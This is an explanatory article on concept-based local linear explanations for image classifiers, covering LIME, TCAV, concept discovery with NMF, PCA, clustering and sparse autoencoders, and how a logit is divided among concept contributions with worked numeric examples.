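# Local linear explanations built from learned concepts, and whether people understand them better than other explanations

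## What is a local linear explanation, and why build it from concepts?

A local linear explanation explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by writing it as a sum. Each term multiplies a score, which measures how much of a feature the input contains, by a weight, which measures how much the model's output changes per unit of that score. In a concept-based explanation, the features are patterns that the model represents internally and that people may be able to name, such as whiskers or a striped texture. The technique belongs to explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of opaque models understandable to the people who build, use or check them.

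Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "zebra". A neural network does this in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the pixels, and each later layer computes a new list from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. *Concept-based explanations*, a lecture by Chen, Covert and Lee (2022), gives the conventional account, in which early layers detect edges, later layers detect parts, and the highest layers detect whole objects. The final layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

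In many image networks the last step is simple enough to write down. The network's final feature maps are grids of activations, one grid per internal channel. The network averages each grid over the whole image and then, in the notation of the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) course, lightly simplified, computes the logit of class c as

$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, a_k + b_c$$

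where $a_k$ is the average of map k, $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects it to class c, and $b_c$ is a constant. So such a network already ends in a weighted sum, and an exact one. The trouble is that the sum often has hundreds or thousands of terms and nobody has a name for channel 413. A good deal of the research on concepts amounts to rewriting this sum in fewer terms that people can recognise.

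### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why a model labelled this photograph of a muddy zebra at dusk "zebra". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole class or dataset, such as the importance of stripes to "zebra" predictions in general. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a particular prediction, and vice versa. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) warns that two inputs from the same class can get contradictory local explanations, which makes users trust the method less.

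### LIME, the model case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, is still the standard example of a local linear explanation. It treats the model as a black box, requiring only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs.

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be interpretable and locally faithful. An interpretable explanation uses terms that make sense to people and are few enough to take in. A locally faithful one matches how the model behaves near the input in question. Because the terms are chosen to make sense to people, they need not be the features the model itself uses. For example, a text classifier may use word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words), while its explanation refers only to which words are present. For images, LIME uses superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.

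The procedure starts by rewriting the input x as a string of ones, one for each word or patch. LIME then switches a random selection of them off, deleting the words or greying out the patches, and asks the model for its output on the altered input. After some thousands of such queries it fits a simple function, the surrogate, that predicts the model's output from the ones and zeros. Altered inputs that stay close to the original count for more in the fit. Formally, the explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

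$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here f is the model, z is an altered input and z′ is its string of ones and zeros. The surrogate is linear, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes surrogates that are unfaithful to the model, and Ω penalizes complex ones. In LIME, Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K nonzero weights. In practice, the algorithm picks K terms with Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

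The textbook chapter *LIME* gives the example of a spam filter that assigns the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. The chapter lists five versions of the comment with parts removed. The two that keep "channel!" still get 0.99, and the three that drop it get 0.17, whatever else is missing. The fitted surrogate therefore puts a large weight on "channel!" and none on "visit" or the smiley.

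Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well the surrogate matches the model on classifiers for book and DVD reviews. They had trained these classifiers to use at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is a good result, but the test was easy because a model that uses only ten words is already close to a short explanation. They acknowledge that when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

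*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and sorts the method's known faults into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. The choice of neighbourhood is perhaps the most troublesome. For tabular data, the standard software sets the neighbourhood's width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The *LIME* chapter finds no good reason for that number and shows a case where a different width turns a positive effect into a negative one. Repeating the random sampling can also change the explanation. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports a significantly smaller error than LIME's with a nonlinear surrogate, on every dataset and classifier it tested. But it also changed how the samples are drawn, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the nonlinear surrogate.

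### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

A better neighbourhood or a closer fit does not improve the terms of the sum, which are a separate problem for images.

Single pixels are poor units of explanation. Changing one hardly changes the prediction, as Verena Haunschmid explains in the image part of the *LIME* chapter, and Li adds in *Detecting Concepts*, a chapter of the same textbook, that one pixel's importance usually means little to a reader. So people view all the pixel weights together as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture that marks the regions that mattered for the prediction. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular related method, goes back only to the last convolutional layer and combines that layer's feature maps according to their gradients. LIME's superpixels give a coarser saliency map.

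All of these show only location. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what that leaves out with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet50, a standard network, labels "shovel". The saliency map highlights part of the picture but doesn't explain the label. The paper's concept-based method names two influential patterns, dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in the training pictures of shovels. People wear ski pants when they clear snow from a driveway, and the network apparently matched these to the astronaut's trousers. This explanation at least makes the mistake understandable and suggests what to test next.

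*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* (2016), a popular article by the method's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, shows the same gap. It explains why a network gave a picture of a tree frog some probability of being a pool table. LIME picked out the frog's hands and eyes, and the inventors added that these look like billiard balls, especially on a green background. They may be right, but LIME would have picked out the same patches if the network had responded to the texture of the skin. Chen and colleagues asked their students the general question of whether colour, texture or shape matters when a map singles out a region.

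Some properties of an image have no specific location, so patches can't express them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole photograph, so no set of present or absent patches can express the reason for the label. Patches also don't correspond across pictures. The fourteenth superpixel of one photograph is unrelated to the fourteenth of another, so a person who has studied ten explanations must work out for themselves what they have in common. A concept such as "stripes", however, is supposed to mean the same thing in every picture.

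I would not push the complaint too far, and a careful reader shouldn't either: location is sometimes enough.

When the network Inception mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, LIME's patches marked the fretboard, which people can recognize without being given a word for it. A second weakness of saliency maps is that they may not be faithful to the network. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) cites an earlier check in which some saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. Such maps are unlikely to describe what the trained network learned.

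### Concepts as directions

To include "stripes" in the sum, a program must be able to measure something inside the network that corresponds to the word. The most widely used method for this is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), introduced by Kim and colleagues. It builds on earlier evidence that meaningful information often lies in combinations of neurons, or directions in the space of activations.

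To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In some cases, 30 pictures of a concept were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary is flat, and most of the striped examples fall on one side of it. The concept direction is the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector, or CAV. This process doesn't change the network, and "striped" need not be one of the classes the network was trained to recognise.

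With a direction v of length one in hand, the next step is to ask how the logit of class k responds to a small push along it:

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\bigl(f(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

Here f(x) is the activation vector at the chosen layer for input x, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the logit. If S(x) is positive, slightly more "striped" would raise the "zebra" logit for this photograph. S(x) is local, and TCAV turns it into a global score by taking the share of a class's images for which it is positive. In Li's example, a score of 0.8 means that slightly more "striped" would raise the "zebra" logit for 80% of the zebra images.

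Even a random set of pictures will yield a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against fresh random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In one layer, "dotted" failed this test despite having scored high for zebras.

TCAV defines a concept direction, but it does not produce a local linear explanation. Its class score counts only signs, so a concept that nudges every zebra image slightly gets the same 1.0 as one that dominates every prediction. And sensitivity alone leaves out how much of the concept the picture contains. A full explanation of one logit needs both quantities:

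$$\text{logit}(x) = b + \sum_j s_j(x)\, w_j + r(x)$$

The concept score $s_j(x)$ measures how strongly concept j is present, and the concept weight $w_j$ is how much the logit changes per unit of that score. Their product is the concept's contribution. The constant b is a baseline, and the residual r(x) is the part of the logit not explained by the concepts. In some methods, the weights also vary with the input.

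Suppose a photograph has a "zebra" logit of 6.2. Stripes, with a score of 2.0 and a weight of 2.5, contribute 2.0 × 2.5 = 5.0. Grassland contributes 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A bridle, which counts against "zebra", contributes −0.7. Adding a baseline of 0.3 gives 5.8, which leaves a residual of 0.4. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 method, ICE, that displays each concept's score, weight and contribution.

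Explanations of this kind are less common than one might expect. As late as October 2026, *Hide and Seek* (Tokas and Nair) reported that most concept methods cannot explain a single image. Its alternative uses a second model to find the concept in the image, masks the concept, and measures how much the output changes, without using directions.

### Where the concepts come from

TCAV starts from concepts that a person has named in advance. The analyst controls which concepts to test, and each direction is tied to examples somebody chose for their meaning. However, TCAV requires labelled pictures and can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. Someone investigating shovels, for example, probably wouldn't think to test ski pants. Other methods discover concepts automatically by searching the activations for recurring patterns, which people then name.

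Another choice is whether to explain a model after training or build the explanation into it. Post-hoc methods such as TCAV and CRAFT explain a network that is already trained. A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, has the explanation built in, because it first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list alone. The self-explaining network SENN learns its concepts without labels, and *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) gives its output as $\theta(x)^T h(x)$, the sum of the concept scores multiplied by their weights. Kim and colleagues note that a built-in explanation is simple to read off but may be burdensome for anyone who already has a model that works well. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, but it must then be shown to reflect the model's internal workings.

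### Three claims

Chen and colleagues caution that concepts are not in themselves explanations. The case for explaining predictions with concepts depends on three claims, which papers often treat as one even though they need different evidence.

The first is that the concepts are recognisable, meaning that people who look at the highest-scoring images can tell what they share, and agree on it. Starting from hand-picked examples helps but doesn't guarantee this, because a direction can pick up anything the examples have in common. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

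The second claim is that the sum is faithful, meaning that the scores and weights together reproduce what the model computes, with only a small residual. This claim is independent of the first. The network's own final layer is a perfectly faithful sum, but nobody can name its terms. Fel and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which a concept makes sense to people but plays no part in the model's classification.

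The third is that the explanation helps people understand the model better. They should be able to predict its output on new inputs, or identify what it relies on, more accurately than people who got a saliency map or no explanation. Even a faithful sum of recognisable concepts might not achieve this, because it could have too many terms to keep in mind or contain only what people would have guessed from the photograph.

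## How are concepts learned from a trained model?

Discovery methods search a network's activations for concepts instead of starting from named ones as TCAV does. These methods look quite different, but they all solve a version of the same problem. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for their method, ICE, in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*.

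ResNet50, the network that mistook an astronaut for a shovel, makes a convenient example. Its last feature maps cover a picture with a grid of 7 by 7 positions, and each position holds 2,048 activations, one per channel. The same filters run over the whole picture, so ICE treats the 2,048 numbers at any position as a description of one patch. Four hundred zebra photographs supply 19,600 patches. ICE stacks their descriptions as the rows of a table V and approximates V by the product of two much smaller tables:

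$$V = SP + U$$

With ten concepts, P has ten rows, each of them a concept direction with 2,048 entries. S has one row per patch and one column per concept, and it holds the concept scores. U is the residual. For a single patch v, the equation reads

$$v = s_1 p_1 + s_2 p_2 + \dots + s_{10}\, p_{10} + u$$

The algorithm chooses S and P to minimize the sum of the squared entries of U. Some loss is certain, because V has about 40 million entries in this example and S and P together have about 216,000.

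A small residual does not determine which directions to use, because different choices of S and P can give the same product SP. For example, an analyst could double a direction and halve its scores, or replace two directions with mixtures of the two and adjust the scores to match. Every method therefore adds rules about what S and P may contain, and these rules largely determine what kind of concepts it finds. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that methods based on clustering, principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders all fit this equation and differ only in their rules.

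### Eyes and mouths

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the rules with two concepts, "mouth" and "eyes". To see this with invented numbers, suppose a layer has two channels, the first responding to mouths and the second to eyes, and the pictures contain four kinds of patch: a mouth (4, 0), a pair of eyes (0, 4), a faint face (1, 1) and a clear face (3, 3).

Principal component analysis (PCA) requires directions at right angles to one another and picks them in order of how much the patches vary along them. It measures each patch relative to the average patch, here (2, 2). The patches vary most along the line from eyes to mouth, so the first direction is (1, −1). This direction alone covers 80% of the variation, but as a concept it means "more mouth and less eyes than average". The mouth has a positive score on it, the eyes have a negative score, and both faces score zero. The second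 direction, (1, 1), means "more of everything".

PCA can also rebuild activations that the network could never produce. Most convolutional networks pass their activations through a ReLU, a function that turns every negative number into zero. But when PCA rebuilds a new patch (5, 0) from the first direction alone, it gets (4.5, −0.5), which has a negative amount of eyes.

k-means clustering sorts the patches into groups and replaces each patch with the centre of its group. In the equation, this means that each row of S contains a single one and otherwise zeros. A patch can't be part mouth and part eyes, and it can't contain a concept weakly. The two faces point in the same direction and differ only in strength, yet k-means needs a separate cluster for each to rebuild both exactly.

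Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either S or P. With two directions, it finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and rebuilds all four patches exactly. The clear face is three units of mouth plus three units of eyes. The constraint tends to produce directions for parts because directions cannot cancel each other. A direction for a whole face would be useless for a patch that shows only a mouth, because no other direction could remove the eyes.

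The total squared error over the four patches shows how much each method gets out of its directions:

| Number of directions | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PCA does so well with one direction partly because it gets the average patch as a free starting point, which NMF lacks.

NMF separates "mouth" from "eyes" in this example only because some patches show a mouth without eyes and others show eyes without a mouth. If the purest patches were (4, 1) and (1, 4), the directions "mouth" and "eyes" would still fit exactly, but so would "mostly mouth" and "mostly eyes", and nothing in the data would favour either pair. Fel and colleagues, who use NMF in CRAFT, acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique. Finding the best one is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently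 in every case. In practice the software holds P fixed and solves for S, then holds S fixed and solves for P, and repeats until the error stops falling, so it may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues found the same ranking in a real network when they ran the three methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, using ten classes and 16,000 images per class. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. NMF set 44% of the scores to zero, compared with none for PCA and 95% for k-means. They also point out that PCA can miss a concept that is present in every image, such as the head in photographs of dogs, because it adds little to the variation. They chose NMF as a compromise, which seems reasonable, although errors above 0.5 mean that all three methods leave a good deal of the activations in U.

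### Segments, patches and crops

The rules on S and P are only half of a method. The other half is what goes into V.

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), an early attempt to do without hand-labelled concepts. ACE takes about 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and clusters the resulting activations with k-means. Then it discards the segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster. In pictures of police vans, for example, asphalt forms a proper cluster because it appears in almost every picture, unlike a patch of grass that appears in only one. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores.

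The segments ACE cuts out have irregular shapes, but the network needs a rectangle, so ACE fills the surroundings with a plain colour, and the network may react to the filler or to the outline. Enlarging the segments also removes any difference in scale and can distort their proportions. And ACE discards outliers without recording what they contained, so it has no real equivalent of U. Zhang and colleagues criticised ACE for this, and they put "invertible" in their title because ICE can rebuild the activations from S and P and pass them on to the rest of the network.

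ICE takes its patches from the feature maps of whole pictures, so it doesn't need to cut the pictures up. It learns P from the pictures of one class. For a new picture, it keeps P fixed and solves only for the scores, so each concept is the same direction in every picture of that class.

CRAFT goes back to pieces of pictures, but uses rectangular crops. Many networks are trained on crops, so a crop needs no filler and is fairly similar to the training data. CRAFT averages the activations over each crop and applies NMF to the averages. It selects pictures by the network's predicted label, not the true one, so the collection for "shovel" includes pictures misclassified as shovels, which are useful for understanding the network's mistakes.

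ICE puts patches from all positions into one table and learns a single set of directions for them, and convolutional filters treat each position in much the same way. Fel and colleagues therefore seem to overstate their criticism that ICE learns localised concepts, so that grass at the top of a picture counts as a different concept from grass at the bottom.

Their other complaint is more serious and applies to every method that works on a single layer. To separate the classes, a network gradually merges everything it has found in the pictures of one class, so a direction near the output may blend several things that people would keep apart. When a concept makes no sense to the analyst, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for it and repeats the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer, which produces a set of sub-concepts. A person decides which concepts need splitting,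 so this step adds some judgement to the method.

None of these methods looks at the prediction while it learns P. NMF spends its directions on whatever makes the activations large and varied, and the classifier may depend on something small. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second penalty to the usual one:

$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert V - SP \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(h(V)\,\Vert\, h(SP)\bigr)$$

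Here h is the rest of the network, followed by the step that converts logits into probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the weight of the second penalty. The change can affect which concepts rank as most important. For pictures of rabbits, the top concept was the head in CRAFT and the fur on the body in FACE. The section on faithfulness discusses whether the extra penalty makes the finished explanation more faithful.

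Researchers also have to choose the number of concepts. ICE typically uses 10 per class, and ACE and CRAFT use 25, with little justification for either number. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which finds concepts with the same kind of NMF as CRAFT, tries every number from 6 to 16 and picks the one whose concepts are most specific to particular classes.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

So far each concept has been a single direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, argue that this restriction is unnecessary. The simplest concept is a single channel. PCA allows concepts that mix channels but requires them to be at right angles to each other, and NMF drops that requirement. MCD lets a concept be a subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions, so that one concept corresponds to several rows of P.

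To find the subspaces, MCD tries to write each patch vector as a sum of as few other patch vectors as possible. Vectors that lie in the same subspace can rebuild one another, so a record of which vectors help to rebuild which others shows how they group together. A clustering algorithm splits this record into groups, and PCA within each group supplies the directions, as many as the group seems to need. MCD then adds one last subspace, at right angles to all the concepts, for everything they can't express. As long as the concepts don't overlap, any patch now splits in exactly one way into a piece for each concept and a residual piece:

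$$v = v^{(1)} + v^{(2)} + \dots + v^{(m)} + v^{\perp}$$

The concept score is the length of the piece. Vielhaben and colleagues report that MCD needs far fewer concepts than single-direction methods to cover the same share of the model's output. However, a length doesn't include direction. Two patches can have the same score on a concept but point in different directions within its subspace, and one may raise the logit while the other lowers it. A concept in MCD therefore has no single concept weight like the one in the zebra example.

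MCD's heatmaps are also hard to read, because they are enlarged from a coarse grid and their blocks run across the edges of objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces HU-MCD, which returns to segments and takes them from the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. HU-MCD runs this model on 400 pictures per class and keeps the segments that cover at least 1% of a picture. It then uses the average number of segments per picture to set the number of concepts.

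HU-MCD avoids ACE's filler by sending a mask through the network with the picture, and the layers discard activations that depend only on the hidden area. The first layer is exempt because strict masking there would blur the outline of small objects such as a car tyre. Grobrügge and colleagues call this arrangement pragmatic but not flawless. Another risk is that the pieces now depend on what a different model segments as an object. If the classifier relies on something without an outline, such as the overall tone of a photograph, HU-MCD may have no segment for it.

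### Negative activations and sparse autoencoders

NMF can't reconstruct negative activations, because sums and products of non-negative numbers are never negative. This is not a problem after a ReLU, but vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of square patches, generally pass both positive and negative activations between their layers. An analyst could shift or clip the activations first, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that this may distort their structure. Most researchers instead use Semi-NMF, which keeps the scores non-negative but lets the directions contain negative numbers. One direction can then partly cancel another, so there is less reason to expect the learned concepts to be parts. PCA and MCD also accept activations of either sign, and Vielhaben and colleagues also applied MCD to a vision transformer.

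Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the newer answer. They came to vision from research on language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies them to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the underlying belief that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown collection. An SAE learns the collection together with a small network that computes the scores:

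$$s = \sigma\bigl((v - b)\,E\bigr), \qquad \hat v = sP + b$$

E is a table of learned numbers called the encoder, P is again the table of concept directions, b is a constant vector, and σ is a function such as a ReLU that makes the scores non-negative. Training reduces the difference between v and its reconstruction $\hat v$ while limiting how many concepts are active. To limit them, one version penalises the sum of the scores, and another, called TopK, keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. An SAE usually has many more concept directions than the layer has channels. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the ratio of directions to channels the expansion factor. With a factor of 8, a layer of 768 channels gets 6,144 concepts. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains on the activations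 of randomly chosen patches at one layer of a vision transformer.

SAEs, like NMF and k-means, map concept scores back to activations linearly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that the mapping from activations to scores is nonlinear. Finding the NMF scores of a new picture means solving a small optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. For a local linear explanation, the mapping from scores to activations is the important one, because its linearity allows the output of a linear final layer to be written as a weighted sum of concept scores.

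SAEs also scale better than NMF, because NMF software generally works on the whole table at once, while an SAE learns from one batch of patches at a time. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found that, on four large vision models, SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately than Semi-NMF or a related method did with the same number of active concepts. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) reports the same advantage over Semi-NMF for four kinds of SAE, on models that handle both pictures and text.

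Their weakness is that the directions depend on the random starting point of training. Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose a further rule for P, that every direction must be a weighted average of activations that occurred, and they report much steadier results with it. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) study mathematically which assumptions would leave only one possible set of concepts.

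### Pictures first, names afterwards

A concept is hard to interpret from a list of 2,048 numbers, so every method shows its concepts through pictures. ICE averages a concept's scores over each training picture and selects the pictures with the highest averages, called prototypes. It then enlarges the grid of scores to the size of the picture, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and highlights the regions above 0.5. For example, a reader might see five photographs of dogs with the ears highlighted. ACE shows the segments themselves next to the pictures they came from. CRAFT shows the crops with the highest scores, and it can also trace a score back to the pixels to produce a heatmap for each concept. However, prototypes show only the highest-scoring pictures, and pictures with middling scores may have less in common.

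Any name for a concept is an interpretation that a person adds at this point. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT produced six directions and some crops, which Fel and colleagues interpreted as the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Such interpretations can go wrong. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) show that the leading concept from FACE for pictures of electric guitars corresponded to a different region each time, so no single word would have fitted it.

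Their own method, LAD, reverses the order. A language model generates 25 concepts for a class, such as "maple neck" and "tuning pegs". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture, then scores how strongly each concept is present at each position. These scores form S. With S fixed, LAD learns only P, the directions that best rebuild the classifier's activations from the scores. For a new picture, it keeps P fixed and solves for the scores, as ICE does. Akash and colleagues show several guitar pictures, and the "maple neck" concept marks the neck in each. But the language model has no access to the classifier, so its list might well omit a concept the classifier uses, such as ski pants for shovels.

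Concepts from labelled data have the same limitation in a stronger form, and Kumar and Ahuja add in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the labelling is subjective. A person drawing up a fixed list of concepts for the class "basketball" would surely include the ball but might not think of the players' jerseys, which ACE found to be the most important concept, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

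TCAV does not rebuild the activations, so it has no residual to measure how much the chosen concepts leave out. Discovery methods have a residual, but no way to check whether a direction corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) combine the two approaches in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. Many different sets of SAE directions rebuild the same activations about equally well, so they test whether a few SAE directions, added together with non-negative weights, can reproduce directions learned from human labels. They treat the labels as only a partial check, since an SAE may also find real patterns that nobody has labelled.

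## How is one prediction divided among the concepts?

After finding the directions P and the scores S, a method calculates how much each concept adds to a particular logit. In a network like ResNet50, this takes only a few lines of algebra because the network ends in a weighted sum of averaged activations.

Write $\bar a$ for the average of a picture's 49 patch vectors, W for the 2,048 weights that connect the channels to one class, and b for that class's constant. The logit is $\bar a W + b$. ICE rewrites every patch vector as its concepts plus a residual, and since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, Zhang and colleagues obtain

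$$\text{logit} = \bar s\,PW + \bar u\,W + b$$

where $\bar s$ holds the picture's average concept scores and $\bar u$ its average residual. PW contains one number per concept, and these numbers are the concept weights. Nothing has to be estimated. If a concept direction consists of 0.5 of one channel and 0.5 of another, and the class gives those channels weights of 2 and 1, the concept weight is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. W can contain negative numbers, so even a concept from NMF can count against a class.

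Suppose ICE finds three concepts for "chain saw", and one photograph gives these (invented) numbers:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Vegetation | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Engine | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The contributions add up to 3.3. Adding a constant of 0.2 and a residual of 0.3 gives 3.8, which is exactly the logit the network computes.

The sum is exact because it includes the residual, which doesn't correspond to any named concept. The residual's effect on the logit depends on its direction as well as its size in the activations. A small $\bar u$ can therefore have a large effect if it lies along the class's weights in W, while a large one adds nothing if it is orthogonal to them.

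A concept's weight means little without its score, because the length of the concept's direction is arbitrary. If the direction for "blade" were twice as long, its score would be 1.0 and its weight 3.0, but its contribution would still be 3.0. Contributions are therefore safer to compare across concepts.

### Two senses of "local"

A second photograph shows the same saw in tall grass. Its scores might be 1.0 for the blade, 2.0 for vegetation and 1.0 for the engine. The weights are still 1.5, −1.0 and 0.8, as they would be for any picture explained with these directions, so the contributions are 1.5, −2.0 and 0.8.

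LIME's explanations are more local than ICE's last-layer explanations, because LIME's weights apply to one input and may be quite different for the next. In ICE's explanations, the model's weights for a class are the same for every picture, and only the scores change. A reader can therefore learn the weights once, but this depends on the network ending in a single linear step.

Fixed weights also make pictures easy to compare. Fel, Boutin and colleagues grouped the pictures of a class by the concept that mattered most in each. For "lemon", the texture of the peel mattered most in about 90% of pictures. In some others the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the network classified only 40% of those correctly. The network had also labelled an orange "lemon", apparently because of its peel. A single ranking of concepts for the whole class would have hidden these differences.

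### Splitting the class's weights instead

ICE splits the activations into concepts and leaves W alone. An earlier method does the reverse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the class's weights over labelled concepts:

$$W = c_1 q_1 + c_2 q_2 + \dots + c_n q_n + r$$

Each $q_i$ is a concept direction, $c_i$ is the concept weight, and r is whatever the concepts leave over. Multiplying by the picture's activations gives the logit:

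$$\text{logit} = \sum_i c_i\,(q_i \cdot \bar a) + r \cdot \bar a + b$$

The concept score is now $q_i \cdot \bar a$, the extent to which the picture's activations point in the direction of the concept.

The directions come from Broden, a probe dataset of pictures labelled with concepts, which researchers use to link a model's behaviour to those concepts. Zhou and colleagues used 660 objects and parts from about 30,000 pictures and trained a classifier to detect each one in the network's activations. To explain a class, the algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever concept leaves the smallest r. It allows only positive values of $c_i$, because "less wall" is harder to understand than "wall".

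For one photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", the concepts that contributed most were hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%) and tail (6.6%). Sculpture and sheep each contributed about 5%, perhaps because gardeners clip hedges into the shapes of animals. The residual was 46.0%. For a photograph labelled "living room", the residual was 40.2%, and the largest concept, wall, contributed 24.8%.

The method is good at showing how two networks make different mistakes. The correct label for a picture of a table covered with playing cards was "recreation room", but ResNet18 predicted "art school" and VGG16 predicted "cafeteria". The main concepts were hand, paper and drawing for ResNet18, and table, chair and map for VGG16.

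But the residuals are large, averaging 65.9% over ResNet50's scene classifications. Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 concepts. Because the method uses only directions that were named from the start, whatever those concepts miss stays in the residual. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast dictionary might not bring the residual to zero, because a network may use visual features for which people have no concept.

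Even when the concepts fit W well, the residual can be large for some pictures. If W = (3, 2, 1) and the concepts "wall" and "sofa" are the first two channels, the leftover r = (0, 0, 1) is a small part of W. But for a picture with activations (2, 1, 4), wall contributes 6, sofa contributes 2 and the residual contributes 4, a third of the total.

When a network has several layers after the feature maps, it has no fixed W to split, so Zhou and colleagues use Grad-CAM's averaged gradient instead. Because this gradient depends on the picture, each picture gets its own weights and possibly its own list of concepts.

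### When more layers follow

The same difficulty arises whenever the concepts come from an earlier layer, as CRAFT's sub-concepts do. The logit is then $h(sP + u)$, where $h$ is the remaining layers and is generally nonlinear. A concept no longer has a single correct weight, so the designer of each method has to choose what to measure.

The simplest choice is the slope. ICE moves each patch vector a tiny step forwards and backwards along a concept direction and averages the effect over all N patches:

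$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} \frac{h(a + \varepsilon p_j) - h(a - \varepsilon p_j)}{2\varepsilon}$$

At the last layer, this average again gives PW, whichever pictures go into it. At earlier layers, the slopes can differ between pictures, so the average may be wrong for the picture being explained. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last layer. Fel and colleagues add that the gradients of large networks are noisy, and that the noise grows with the number of layers between the concept and the output.

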